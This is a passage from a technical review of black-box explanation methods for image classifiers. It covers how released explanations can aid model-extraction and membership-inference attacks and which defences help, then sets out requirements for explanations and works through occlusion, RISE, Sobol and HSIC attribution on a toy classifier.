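where $\theta$ is the angle between the map and the true gradient. If the two point the same way, the bias is zero and the map is very useful. If they are unrelated, the map leads the attacker astray. This is an argument for releasing maps that don't resemble the gradient. Removing the plus and minus signs is not enough, because the attacker can still use the map to concentrate the changes on pixels where the gradient is large.

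### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Refusing to return explanations only works against attackers who would have got them from the service. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways attackers obtain explanations, and each calls for different controls.

| How the attacker obtains the explanation | Example | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A customer receives a heat map with each prediction | Release less detail; limit queries per customer |
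| The attacker derives it | The attacker explains a home-made copy of the model | Protect the predictions too |
| It leaks from someone else | A thief obtains a patient's stored heat map | Restrict access, storage time and sharing |
| The attacker has privileged access | An insider uses data available during training or debugging | Restrict what staff and auditors can see |
| The operator publishes a general explanation | A simple model that approximates the whole classifier | Test for leaks before publication |

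The most difficult case for an operator that withholds gradients is an attacker who derives the explanation independently, either by applying a query-only method to the scores or by training a rough copy of the classifier and computing gradients on that. *Explanation leaks* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced XaMEA, an attack that combines predictions with heat maps to copy a model. The attack also works on models that return no explanations.

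Reviews differ on how well an attacker can copy a model without the target's own explanation maps. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that the copies were as accurate as copies of models that return explanations. Oksuz and colleagues write that maps made by the attacker preserve part of the advantage. On either account, turning off the explanation service would not have removed the whole advantage.

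### What LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM add to copying

To measure what an explanation contributes, one has to run the same attack with and without it. Oksuz and colleagues write this as

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is a measure of success, such as the copy's accuracy, $A$ is the attack, $o$ is the prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. Many experiments change the attack as well as the explanation, so their results say little about $\Delta_{\text{XAI}}$.

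For image classifiers, the joint training on predictions and heat maps described earlier provides one of the cleaner comparisons, with a gain of up to 9.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Another attack, DMEAE, starts without any real images and uses maps from Grad-CAM or LIME, a query-only method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the input. Oksuz and colleagues report that DMEAE produced better copies of the classifier than two older attacks on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, but this comparison is less informative because the attacks differed in more than the maps.

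*AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an earlier paper by Oksuz and others, instead uses explanations to create new queries. Its targets are mostly classifiers of tabular data, such as medical records. The attacker starts with a few records, asks for a LIME or SHAP explanation of each, and changes the features that the explanation ranks highest. (SHAP divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory.) For a logistic regression model trained on breast cancer data, 100 queries produced a copy that closely agreed with the original.

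On images, the attack was ineffective when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. This is probably because changing one pixel rarely affects the classifier's answer, so knowing the most important pixel doesn't help the attacker choose the next query. The result does not carry over to every LIME map, because LIME usually scores whole regions of an image, and DMEAE uses the map to train the copy, not to choose which pixel to change.

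Even on tabular data, the ranking may not have been what made *AUTOLYCUS* work. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the highest-ranked features with random ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Across six datasets and five types of model, the copy agreed with the original an average of 0.16 percentage points less often with the SHAP ranking than with random features, and 0.64 points less often with the LIME ranking, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

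A by-product of LIME did help. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges, and its explanations show where these begin and end. Using those boundary values in new queries improved agreement by up to 41 points. But the boundaries are only quartiles of the data that LIME was given, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. In the 12 cases where the service's boundaries had clearly helped, boundaries calculated by the attacker did as well. The service's boundaries had a clear advantage, averaging 5.41 points, only when the attacker had no examples of most of the classes.

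Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requests no explanations. On datasets with numerical features, it beat *AUTOLYCUS* by about 7 points. The success of an attack that uses explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations revealed anything secret. Magara and colleagues did not test neural networks or images, so their results don't show that heat maps are harmless.

### Defences

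An operator can make the outputs coarser by rounding the scores, returning only the highest ones, or returning only the label. When Ilyas and colleagues limited their attack to the top 10 of 1,000 class probabilities, its success rate fell only from 99.2% to 95.5%, but the average number of queries rose from 24,780 to 104,342. Attackers who see only the label can still search along the boundary where it changes. In *AUTOLYCUS*, rounding the explanations had no effect on the attack.

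Coarser outputs also make honest explanations worse. In the toy classifier from the beginning, hiding A or B lowers the cow score by 0.6, while hiding C lowers it by only 0.2. Each change flips the label from "cow" to "sheep", because the cow score falls below the sheep score, which stays at 0.8. An explainer that receives only labels and hides one region at a time would therefore rate A, B and C as equally important.

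Adding noise to a heat map can hide its exact values but still leave enough of the pattern for an attacker to use. In the DMEAE experiments, altering the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Noise also failed to stop the attack in *AUTOLYCUS*, and sometimes made it more effective. If a service adds fresh noise to each reply, an attacker may also be able to remove much of it by repeating the same query and averaging the heat maps.

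The membership results for modified maps were better, but those modifications targeted membership inference and may not prevent copying. *XRAND* (2023), another defence with a narrow purpose, randomises explanations to hide which features matter most, so that attackers can't use them to design a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Oksuz and colleagues note that its published evaluation does not cover extraction, membership inference or reconstruction.

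Noise also has to cover every output an attacker can use. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds noise to the scores but not to the explanations. Attacks that used LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training example above a random new one, so guessing would give 0.5.

**Differential privacy.** This is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee, and it protects the people in the training data. A training procedure $T$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible results,

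$$\Pr[T(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in R]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one patient's scan can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor can be as high as 148, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. Explanations computed only from a differentially private model keep the guarantee, however many the operator releases.

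The guarantee of differential privacy does not cover the picture that a new user submits, because that picture is not in the training data. It also doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model. Allana and colleagues report that differential privacy can make both the model and its explanations less accurate, and that explanation quality can fall more for minority groups.

Query limits slow down copying of the model and make adversarial examples harder to find. They work less well when the attacker can open many accounts, or when each reply is very informative, because the attacker then needs fewer replies. They don't work at all when the model runs on a device the attacker controls.

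Query limits also obstruct query-only explanation. Methods like RISE may need thousands of masked copies of one picture. In traffic monitored for attacks, these queries can look much like the search for an adversarial example, which also uses thousands of variations on one picture. A limit strict enough to stop the search would stop the explainer too. At 5,000 queries per picture, explaining five pictures would take as many queries as Ilyas and colleagues needed, on average, to mislead the ImageNet classifier once.

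The operator could run the query-only explainer on its own server and return only the map. Customers could then have a low query limit, but they would have to trust the operator's map, just as they would with Grad-CAM. Or the operator could give approved assessors a much higher limit so they could run the explainer themselves. Their accounts would need strong protection, because anyone who took one over would have enough queries to attack the classifier.

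## What must an explanation of one class decision provide?

An assessor who may query a classifier a few thousand times must decide what the explanation should provide. There are seven requirements, and the assessor can check most of them without access to the network's gradients or weights.

| Requirement | Meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Query access only | The explainer submits images and reads labels or scores | Run it on an interface that offers nothing else |
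| Dependence on the target class | The map changes with the target if the classifier uses different evidence for the two classes | Compare maps of one image for two classes |
| Faithfulness | The map matches what the class score depends on | Hide or restore regions and watch the score |
| Stability | A repeated run, or a tiny change to the image that leaves the scores alone, gives nearly the same map | Repeat with new random masks; add slight noise |
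| Bounded queries | The number of queries has a limit fixed in advance | Count every query, including those spent on tuning |
| Stated uncertainty | Each value comes with a margin of error | See how often the margins contain the values from a much longer run |
| Limited disclosure | The explanation helps an attacker no more than the operator has accepted | Run the same attack with and without it |

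### One image, two maps

The toy classifier from the beginning shows why the target class matters. From a base of 0.1, A and B together add 0.6 to the cow score and C adds 0.2, while C or D adds 0.7 to the sheep score. Four regions allow only 16 masks, so we can try them all. A region's score is the average class score over the eight masks that show it minus the average over the eight that hide it. The cow score averages 0.5 with A visible and 0.2 with A hidden, so A gets 0.3 in the cow map.

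| Region | Cow | Sheep | Cow minus sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

A and B matter only for "cow" and D matters only for "sheep", so no single map could explain both scores. The second map needs no extra queries, because each query returns both scores.

Many popular methods do badly on this requirement. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared maps of the same photograph for the classifier's first- and second-ranked classes. It measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped, and tested whether the median overlap was below half. Most of the five methods examined gave nearly identical maps for both classes, across four convolutional networks and two datasets. All five are relatives of Grad-CAM and need the network's internals, so the result doesn't carry over to query-only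 methods. The same test can still be used on those methods, because it needs only the finished maps.

A large overlap can still be correct, because the top two classes are often similar, such as tiger shark and great white shark, and the classifier may use the same fin for both. A small overlap proves little, since two maps of random noise would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass the test. The test is most informative when the two classes belong to different objects in the picture.

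An explainer can also fail to explain the target class if it explains the wrong quantity. GEEX, the method of Cai and Wunder, estimates a gradient from queries. It can explain either the logit of a chosen class or a loss that compares all the class probabilities with a uniform distribution. The loss shows which pixels are informative for the classifier in general. To explain one class decision, we want the logit version because it is closely tied to one class, though Cai and Wunder count that tie as a shortcoming.

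### Why this class rather than that one?

The cow map is a pointwise explanation because it explains one class alone ("why cow?"). Someone who expected "sheep" is more likely to ask "why cow rather than sheep?", which is about the difference between two scores. An explanation of that difference is called contrastive.

The two can differ for the same region. Seeing C raises the cow score, so C is evidence for "cow". But on average it raises the sheep score by more, so C is evidence against "cow rather than sheep". A user who saw only the cow map might wrongly think C helped "cow" win.

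(If we hid one region at a time from the full image, C would look different again. With D still visible, hiding C costs the cow score 0.2 and the sheep score nothing, so C seems to favour "cow". Both results are correct, but for different sets of masks. Sarpong and Commey turn this into a principle: when two methods make different choices of this kind, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model.)

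*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the contrastive question to visual concepts instead of regions. It divides the difference between two logits among the concepts, and separates concepts with an effect shared by both classes from those with a one-sided or directly contrastive effect. In the toy classifier, C is shared, while A, B and D are one-sided.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, add a distinction between single classes and groups of classes. "Why husky?" is the usual pointwise question about one class. For the other four questions they propose these tests, each of which hides the pixels that the map ranks highest:

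| Question | Number to explain | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky rather than shih-tzu? | Husky minus shih-tzu | CCS: the lead of shih-tzu over husky |
| Why husky rather than another dog? | Husky minus the sum of the other dogs | CGC: the fall in husky and the mean rise in the other dogs |
| Why dog? | Sum of all dogs | PGS: the mean fall across dogs |
| Why dog rather than cat? | Sum of dogs minus sum of cats | CGS: the mean fall across dogs and the mean rise across cats |

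They black out 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the curve. Higher is better. That costs nine masked images per map, so an outsider can afford it. (Anyone reusing CCS should check the sign, because its formula swaps the names that the experiments give to the two classes.)

All the methods that Elisha and colleagues compared need the network's internals, including the one labelled SHAP, which is a gradient version. Scores were much higher for "why dog?" than for "why husky rather than shih-tzu?", but the tests measure different quantities on different scales, so their conclusion that groups are easier to explain seems premature.

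### Logits, probabilities and hidden rivals

Suppose the toy scores are logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The full image then gives "cow" a probability of 52.5%. Hiding C and D lowers the cow logit from 0.9 to 0.7, but it also lowers the sheep logit from 0.8 to 0.1, so the probability of "cow" rises to 64.6%. C and D together therefore support "cow" when measured by the logit but count against it when measured by the probability.

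Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the general relationship for gradients. With $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $S_c$ for its logit, it amounts to

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i P_i\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, so evidence that raises every logit equally cancels out and the most likely rival classes count most. A map of a softmax probability is therefore already contrastive. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) re-implemented a contrastive method in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and also concluded that starting the backward pass after the softmax was a simple way to get the contrast.

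The difference between logit maps and probability maps shrinks as the number of classes grows, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). The difference still matters for a medical classifier with two classes, because the softmax probability of "tumour" depends only on the difference between the two logits. Its probability map therefore always shows why the classifier favours "tumour" over "healthy".

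Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining probabilities over logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the image, it can completely change a map that explains a logit. Two networks that return the same probabilities could then get very different logit maps.

They make an exception for methods that work poorly when the probability is close to 100%, and query-only methods can have this problem too. If the target class leads a single rival by 10 logits, its probability is 99.995%. If hiding a region cuts that lead to 6 logits, which is a large change, the probability falls only to 99.75%.

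For the contrastive question there is a way round this that needs no logits, because the softmax formula gives

$$\log P_a - \log P_b = S_a - S_b$$

An explainer that receives only probabilities can explain the exact logit difference between two classes if the interface reports both probabilities to enough decimal places, but it can't recover either logit separately. An explanation should use the target's logit to answer "why cow?", if the interface returns it, and the logit difference to answer "why cow rather than sheep?".

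### Regions that count against a class

Most heat maps show only the pixels that support a class. Kang, Jung and Lee (2019), in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, looked instead for pixels that raise the class's probability when blurred. In a photograph that the network linked to "abaya", a robe worn by Muslim women, blurring a moustache raised the probability of that class.

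The researchers' first attempt gave a different mask on every run. They suspected the softmax, because the target's probability can rise through either a rise in its own logit or a fall in the others, so they separated the two cases. One version of the search penalises changes in the average logit of the other classes, to find pixels that obscure the target. The other penalises changes in the target's logit while lowering the probabilities of the other classes. When the target was "mobile home", the first version blurred windows and the second blurred parts of a truck. In their examples, the masks no longer varied from run to run.

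On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring less than 4% of the pixels raised the top class's probability, closing 45% to 49% of its gap to 100% on average.

The separation is less strict than it sounds, because with 1,000 classes, one rival's logit can fall by 10 while the average over the other classes moves by only about 0.01. This may have happened in one of the examples, where blurring the end of a tusk changed the answer from "tusker" at 72.1% to "African elephant" at 72.3%. Kang and colleagues present the tusk as a factor for the target class, but a long tusk is also obvious evidence for "tusker".

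The search is not query-only either, despite the paper's title, because it adjusts its mask with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. A query-only explainer with access to logits can separate the two cases more directly by making one map for the target class and one for each serious rival, and keeping the sign of every value.

### Scoring a map against the classifier

The deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues test whether a map ranks pixels correctly by importance. For deletion, we remove pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plot the class score against the fraction removed. For insertion, we start from a hidden or blurred image and add pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under its curve. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

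Here are the cow scores for the order in the cow map and for its reverse. Each step is a quarter of the image, and straight lines connect the points.

| Test and order | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, D C B A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
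| Insertion, D C B A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Both tests score the right order better than its reverse, but they are not perfect guides. For example, the order A, C, B, D gets a deletion score of 0.25 because hiding B has no effect once A is hidden.

On real images the result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with black, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore pixels to it, because the classifier might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon.

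The pointing game measures a map's agreement with people, which may be useful, but it doesn't test faithfulness to the classifier. It counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts, averaged over the classes. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map will miss the box. A random point, meanwhile, will hit a box that covers 60% of the picture 60% of the time.

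Unlike these scores, infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, uses the size of the map's values. It compares the drop in class score that the map predicts for a change to the image with the actual drop, and averages the squared error over many such changes. In the toy cow map, A and B have 0.3 each, so the map correctly predicts that hiding both lowers the class score by 0.6. But it also predicts a drop of 0.3 for hiding A alone, when the actual drop is 0.6. No other pair of values would fix this, because hiding A, hiding B and hiding both all lower the score by 0.6, and a map with one number per region can't show that the 0.6 depends on both regions being visible.

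### The axioms

Researchers also judge methods by axioms, which are properties that one can prove instead of measuring. Cai and Wunder use four:

- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature gets a value other than zero.
- **Insensitivity:** a feature that the score never depends on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map.
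- **Linearity:** the map for a weighted sum of two scores is the same weighted sum of their two maps.

All query-only methods satisfy implementation invariance by construction, provided that both runs use the same random masks and "output" means whatever the interface returns. This is a weak guarantee, since a method that always returned a blank map would also satisfy it.

The other three depend on the method. Sarpong and Commey say that RISE, LIME and occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) satisfy sensitivity, but the axiom covers only images that differ from the baseline in one feature. For the toy sheep score, hiding one region at a time gives all four regions zero because C and D stand in for each other, and this useless map doesn't violate the axiom.

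These three methods satisfy insensitivity only under certain conditions. A random sample of masks may show D more often when A and B are visible, which gives D some credit for "cow". A method that scores whole regions also gives credit to every irrelevant pixel inside an important region.

Linearity lets us subtract the sheep map from the cow map to get the contrastive map without further queries. GEEX's version of Integrated Gradients has this property when it explains logits but not when it uses the cross-entropy loss. Methods that search for the best mask generally lack this property, so they need a new search for each contrastive question.

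### Where the requirements conflict

A more detailed explanation requires more queries. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions to score. Even though RISE draws its random masks on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

Cai and Wunder's experiments show that a map can get worse when its detail is too fine for the number of samples. With 5,000 samples on ImageNet, noise that varied from pixel to pixel produced a map that scored 0.9026 on a deletion test, where higher is better. Coarser noise, drawn on an 80 by 80 grid and stretched to 299 by 299, raised the score to 0.9449. Deleting pixels in random order scored 0.8381, so the gain is larger than it looks. On small pictures of clothes, coarser noise lowered the score slightly, from 0.8814 to 0.8764.

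A more precise explanation also requires more queries. Suppose we sampled 100 random masks for the toy cow map instead of trying all 16. The value for D, which should be zero, would have a 95% margin of about ±0.11, so D could easily look half as important as C. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so getting it down to ±0.01 would take about 12,000 masks.

These margins cover only the variation from random sampling, not the effect of using another baseline, other regions or a probability in place of a logit. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report those choices along with the number of samples, the random seeds and the variance.

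Stability needs to be checked on the image being explained, because an average over a dataset can stay the same while individual maps change. RISE's average deletion score on ImageNet varied by only 0.0005 over three runs with ResNet50, but Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy. For small changes to the image, the usual measure of stability is the largest change in the map within a given distance of the original image. Someone without access to the model's gradients or weights can only try some of those changes, so the result may understate the worst case.

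Smoothing a map makes it more stable. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing does not make a map less faithful, as measured by infidelity. But a smoothed map describes the classifier's average behaviour on similar images, which may differ from its behaviour on the image being explained.

Contrastive explanation conflicts with limiting disclosure. It needs the rival class's score, which an interface that returns only the top few classes may omit. Explanation maps for several classes also made it easier for Zhao and colleagues to reconstruct private faces. As a compromise, an operator could let the assessor name one rival per image and return only the scores of the predicted class and that rival.

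## How do random masks show which regions matter?

The simplest query-only method, occlusion, hides one patch of the image at a time, reruns the classifier and records how far the target score falls. It goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who slid a grey square across photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a network recognised the object or just its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the predicted class became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to some text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel.

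Occlusion gives region $i$ the value

$$O_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with region } i \text{ hidden})$$

The toy classifier adds 0.6 to the cow score if A and B are both visible, and 0.2 if C is visible. It adds 0.7 to the sheep score if at least one of C and D is visible. For "cow", occlusion produces a sensible map, with 0.6 each for A and B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. For "sheep", it gives every region zero, because either C or D is enough to add the full 0.7. A photograph of two sheep could cause the same problem, since hiding either animal leaves the other in view.

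Hiding regions C and D together would show that they matter, but we don't know in advance which regions to combine. A 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells and more than 500 trillion possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, tests a random sample of these masks.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE defines the importance of pixel $j$ as the average target score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

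$$R_j = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x \odot M) \mid M_j = 1\big]$$

The mask $M$ has a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel, which turns hidden pixels black.

To calculate this average, we can write it as a sum over every possible mask $m$. Masks that hide pixel $j$ should not count, and multiplying each term by $m_j$ removes them:

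$$R_j = \frac{1}{P(M_j = 1)} \sum_m S_c(x \odot m)\; m_j\; P(M = m)$$

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses

$$R_j \approx \frac{1}{N\,P(M_j=1)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c\big(x \odot M^{(n)}\big)\, M^{(n)}_j$$

The heat map is therefore a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score it produced. Every query contributes to the value of every pixel, so the number of queries does not have to grow with the number of pixels.

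Hiding each pixel independently would work badly. The masked image would look like static, and small changes in scattered pixels can make a network's scores jump. There would also be $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks for a 224 by 224 picture, so a few thousand would be a very thin sample. RISE draws its masks in three steps instead:

1. Make each cell of a 7 by 7 grid visible with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly from each cell to the next so that the mask has no sharp edges.
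3. Cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The shifts vary where the cell boundaries fall. The blending leaves some pixels partly visible, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that we must ignore this blending for $R_j$ to be exactly the average score when pixel $j$ is visible.

### Why an irrelevant region gets 0.35

The toy classifier is small enough to calculate RISE exactly, with each region visible half the time. If A is visible, B is also visible half the time, which adds 0.3 to the cow score on average, and C adds another 0.1. Together with the base of 0.1, that gives A a value of 0.5. The full results are:

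| Target class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Sheep | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

RISE identifies C and D as important for "sheep", which occlusion failed to do. A quarter of the masks hide both regions, and those masks lower the sheep score to 0.1.

But D has a value of 0.35 for "cow", even though it has no effect on the cow score. Because D has no effect, the average cow score over the masks that show D is the same as the average over all masks, which is 0.35. Only the differences between values are meaningful, so D's value does not mean that it matters 70% as much as A. A and B are 0.15 higher than D, and C is 0.1 higher.

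*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains this by comparing RISE with the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory. The Banzhaf value is the average score with a region visible minus the average with it hidden, while RISE uses only the first average. The values in the previous section's cow map (0.3 for A and B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D) are Banzhaf values. Differences between regions are exactly twice as large in that map as in the RISE map, so both maps rank the regions in the same order.

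The missing subtraction also adds noise. Suppose a classifier gives every masked image a score of 0.9, so the correct map is flat. With 4,000 on-off masks, however, some regions are visible slightly more often than others by chance, and the map's values vary with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Software that stretches the map over the full range of colours would turn this variation into convincing hot spots. Dividing by the number of masks that showed each region removes the problem in this example and requires no extra queries.

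*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) uses CorrRISE, a variant for face recognition that replaces the weighted average with the correlation between a pixel's visibility and the score. Irrelevant pixels then get values near zero, and pixels that lower the score get negative values.

The ranking of regions also depends on how much of the image stays visible. In the toy classifier, if each region is visible with probability $q$, A's lead over D is $0.6q(1-q)$ and C's lead over D is $0.2(1-q)$, so A ranks above C only if $q$ is greater than 1/3. With $q = 0.2$, B is usually hidden when A is visible, so A scores 0.26 and C scores 0.324. With $q$ close to 1, the masks rarely hide more than one region, and the ratio of A's lead to C's approaches the 3 to 1 that occlusion gives.

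These complications arise because regions interact. If each region contributed separately to the score, RISE with $q = 1/2$ would give it half its contribution plus a constant shared by all regions, and occlusion would rank the regions in the same order. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives a similar result for the last layer of a network: when that layer is linear, RISE matches the gradient multiplied by the input, apart from a scaling factor and an added constant.

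### How well did RISE do in 2018?

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. They compared RISE with three other methods at explaining the top class for ImageNet photographs. A better explanation has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
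|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column, even against Grad-CAM, a white-box method. But on the deletion metric for VGG16, it led LIME by only about 0.003, and the standard deviation over three runs of RISE was 0.0025.

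RISE also used many more queries than the other two query-only methods. LIME used 1,000. Occlusion moved a 64-by-64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time, which makes 441 positions if the square stays inside the image. The table can't show how much of RISE's advantage came from the extra queries rather than the method.

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of the map lies on the labelled object. On VGG16, RISE did best, scoring 87.3% on the VOC photographs and 50.7% on the harder COCO photographs, against 80.0% and 49.6% for the best white-box method in the comparison. On ResNet50, white-box methods did better. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, scored 90.6% and 58.4%, while RISE scored 88.9% and 55.6%. CAM works only on networks that average each feature map just before the final classification layer, so it could not be used on VGG16.

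Petsiuk and colleagues took the other methods' pointing-game results from an earlier publication. A later team re-ran the test with its own choice of methods, and Grad-CAM beat RISE in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. The exception was VGG16 on VOC, where RISE scored 86.9% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. Always pointing at the image centre scored 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO, so the gaps between good methods are small compared with their improvement over this baseline.

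In the noisy maps that Petsiuk and colleagues show, RISE picks out the important features but leaves bright patches in the background. They attribute this partly to the limited number of masks and say it happens especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

### Measuring variance: the Sobol method

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) re-ran the pointing game in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Their own method uses Sobol indices, which engineers use to find which inputs of a complicated simulation cause most of the variation in its output. Here the inputs are the regions' mask values and the output is the class score of the masked image, $y = S_c(x \odot M)$.

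Each region has two indices. The first-order index measures its effect on its own, and the total index also includes its joint effects with other regions:

$$F_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid M_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ is the set of mask values for all regions except $i$. To get $T_i$, we hold $M_{\sim i}$ fixed, measure how much the score varies when only the mask value of region $i$ changes, and average this over all values of $M_{\sim i}$.

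When region B is visible, switching region A on and off changes the cow score by 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.09. A has no effect when B is hidden, so the average variance is 0.045. Dividing this by 0.0775, the variance of the cow score over all masks, gives a $T_A$ of 0.58. The first-order index $F_A$ is only 0.29. The difference is A's joint effect with B, which exists because neither region adds anything to the cow score without the other.

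(With masks that only switch regions on and off, $F_i$ is the square of the correlation that CorrRISE uses.)

Fel and colleagues estimate $T_i$ with two sets of $N$ masks, $P$ and $Q$. For each region $i$, they copy the masks in $P$ but take the value of that one region from $Q$. Writing $P^{(i)}$ for the altered copies and $\hat V$ for the variance of the scores, the estimate is

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y\big(P_n\big) - y\big(P_n^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2$$

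With $d$ regions, this takes $N(d+2)$ queries, $N$ for each of the two original sets and $N$ for each region. (The queries on $Q$ are needed only for the first-order indices.) Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and $N = 32$, or 3,936 queries, about half of the 8,000 they used for RISE. Their masks can dim a region partially, and they spread the masks evenly over the possible values instead of drawing them purely at random.

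On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the Sobol method had better (lower) deletion scores than RISE on all four networks tested. For ResNet50V2, Sobol scored 0.121 and RISE 0.127, while removing pixels in random order scored 0.235. Sobol still scored 0.123 with 1,968 queries, but with 492 it scored 0.151, worse than RISE. Ranking regions by the first-order index alone scored 0.170, so the joint effects mattered a great deal.

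Occlusion scored 0.350 in this test, much worse than random order, and it was also worse than random on the other three networks. Ignoring joint effects should not make it do that badly, and in Petsiuk and colleagues' test it came fairly close to Grad-CAM. The ranking may have been reversed, because Fel and colleagues describe occlusion as giving each patch the score that remains after hiding it, which is highest for patches that don't matter.

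A Sobol index is a share of variance, so it can't be negative. If hiding a dog raises the probability of "cat", the dog gets a high value in the cat map. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version, which multiplies $T_i$ by the sign of the occlusion value $O_i$. It did better in three of the four pointing-game tests, where pictures often contain several kinds of object, but worse on ImageNet deletion. It also misses the regions that occlusion misses. In the toy sheep map, C and D have total indices of 0.67 but occlusion values of zero, so the signed map is blank.

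### Measuring dependence: the HSIC method

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the score depends on whether a region is visible. HSIC is zero if the score and the region's visibility are independent, and positive if they are related in any way, including ways that leave the average score unchanged.

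It works by comparing pairs of masked images. We first need a measure of how similar two scores $y$ and $y'$ are:

$$l(y, y') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-y')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

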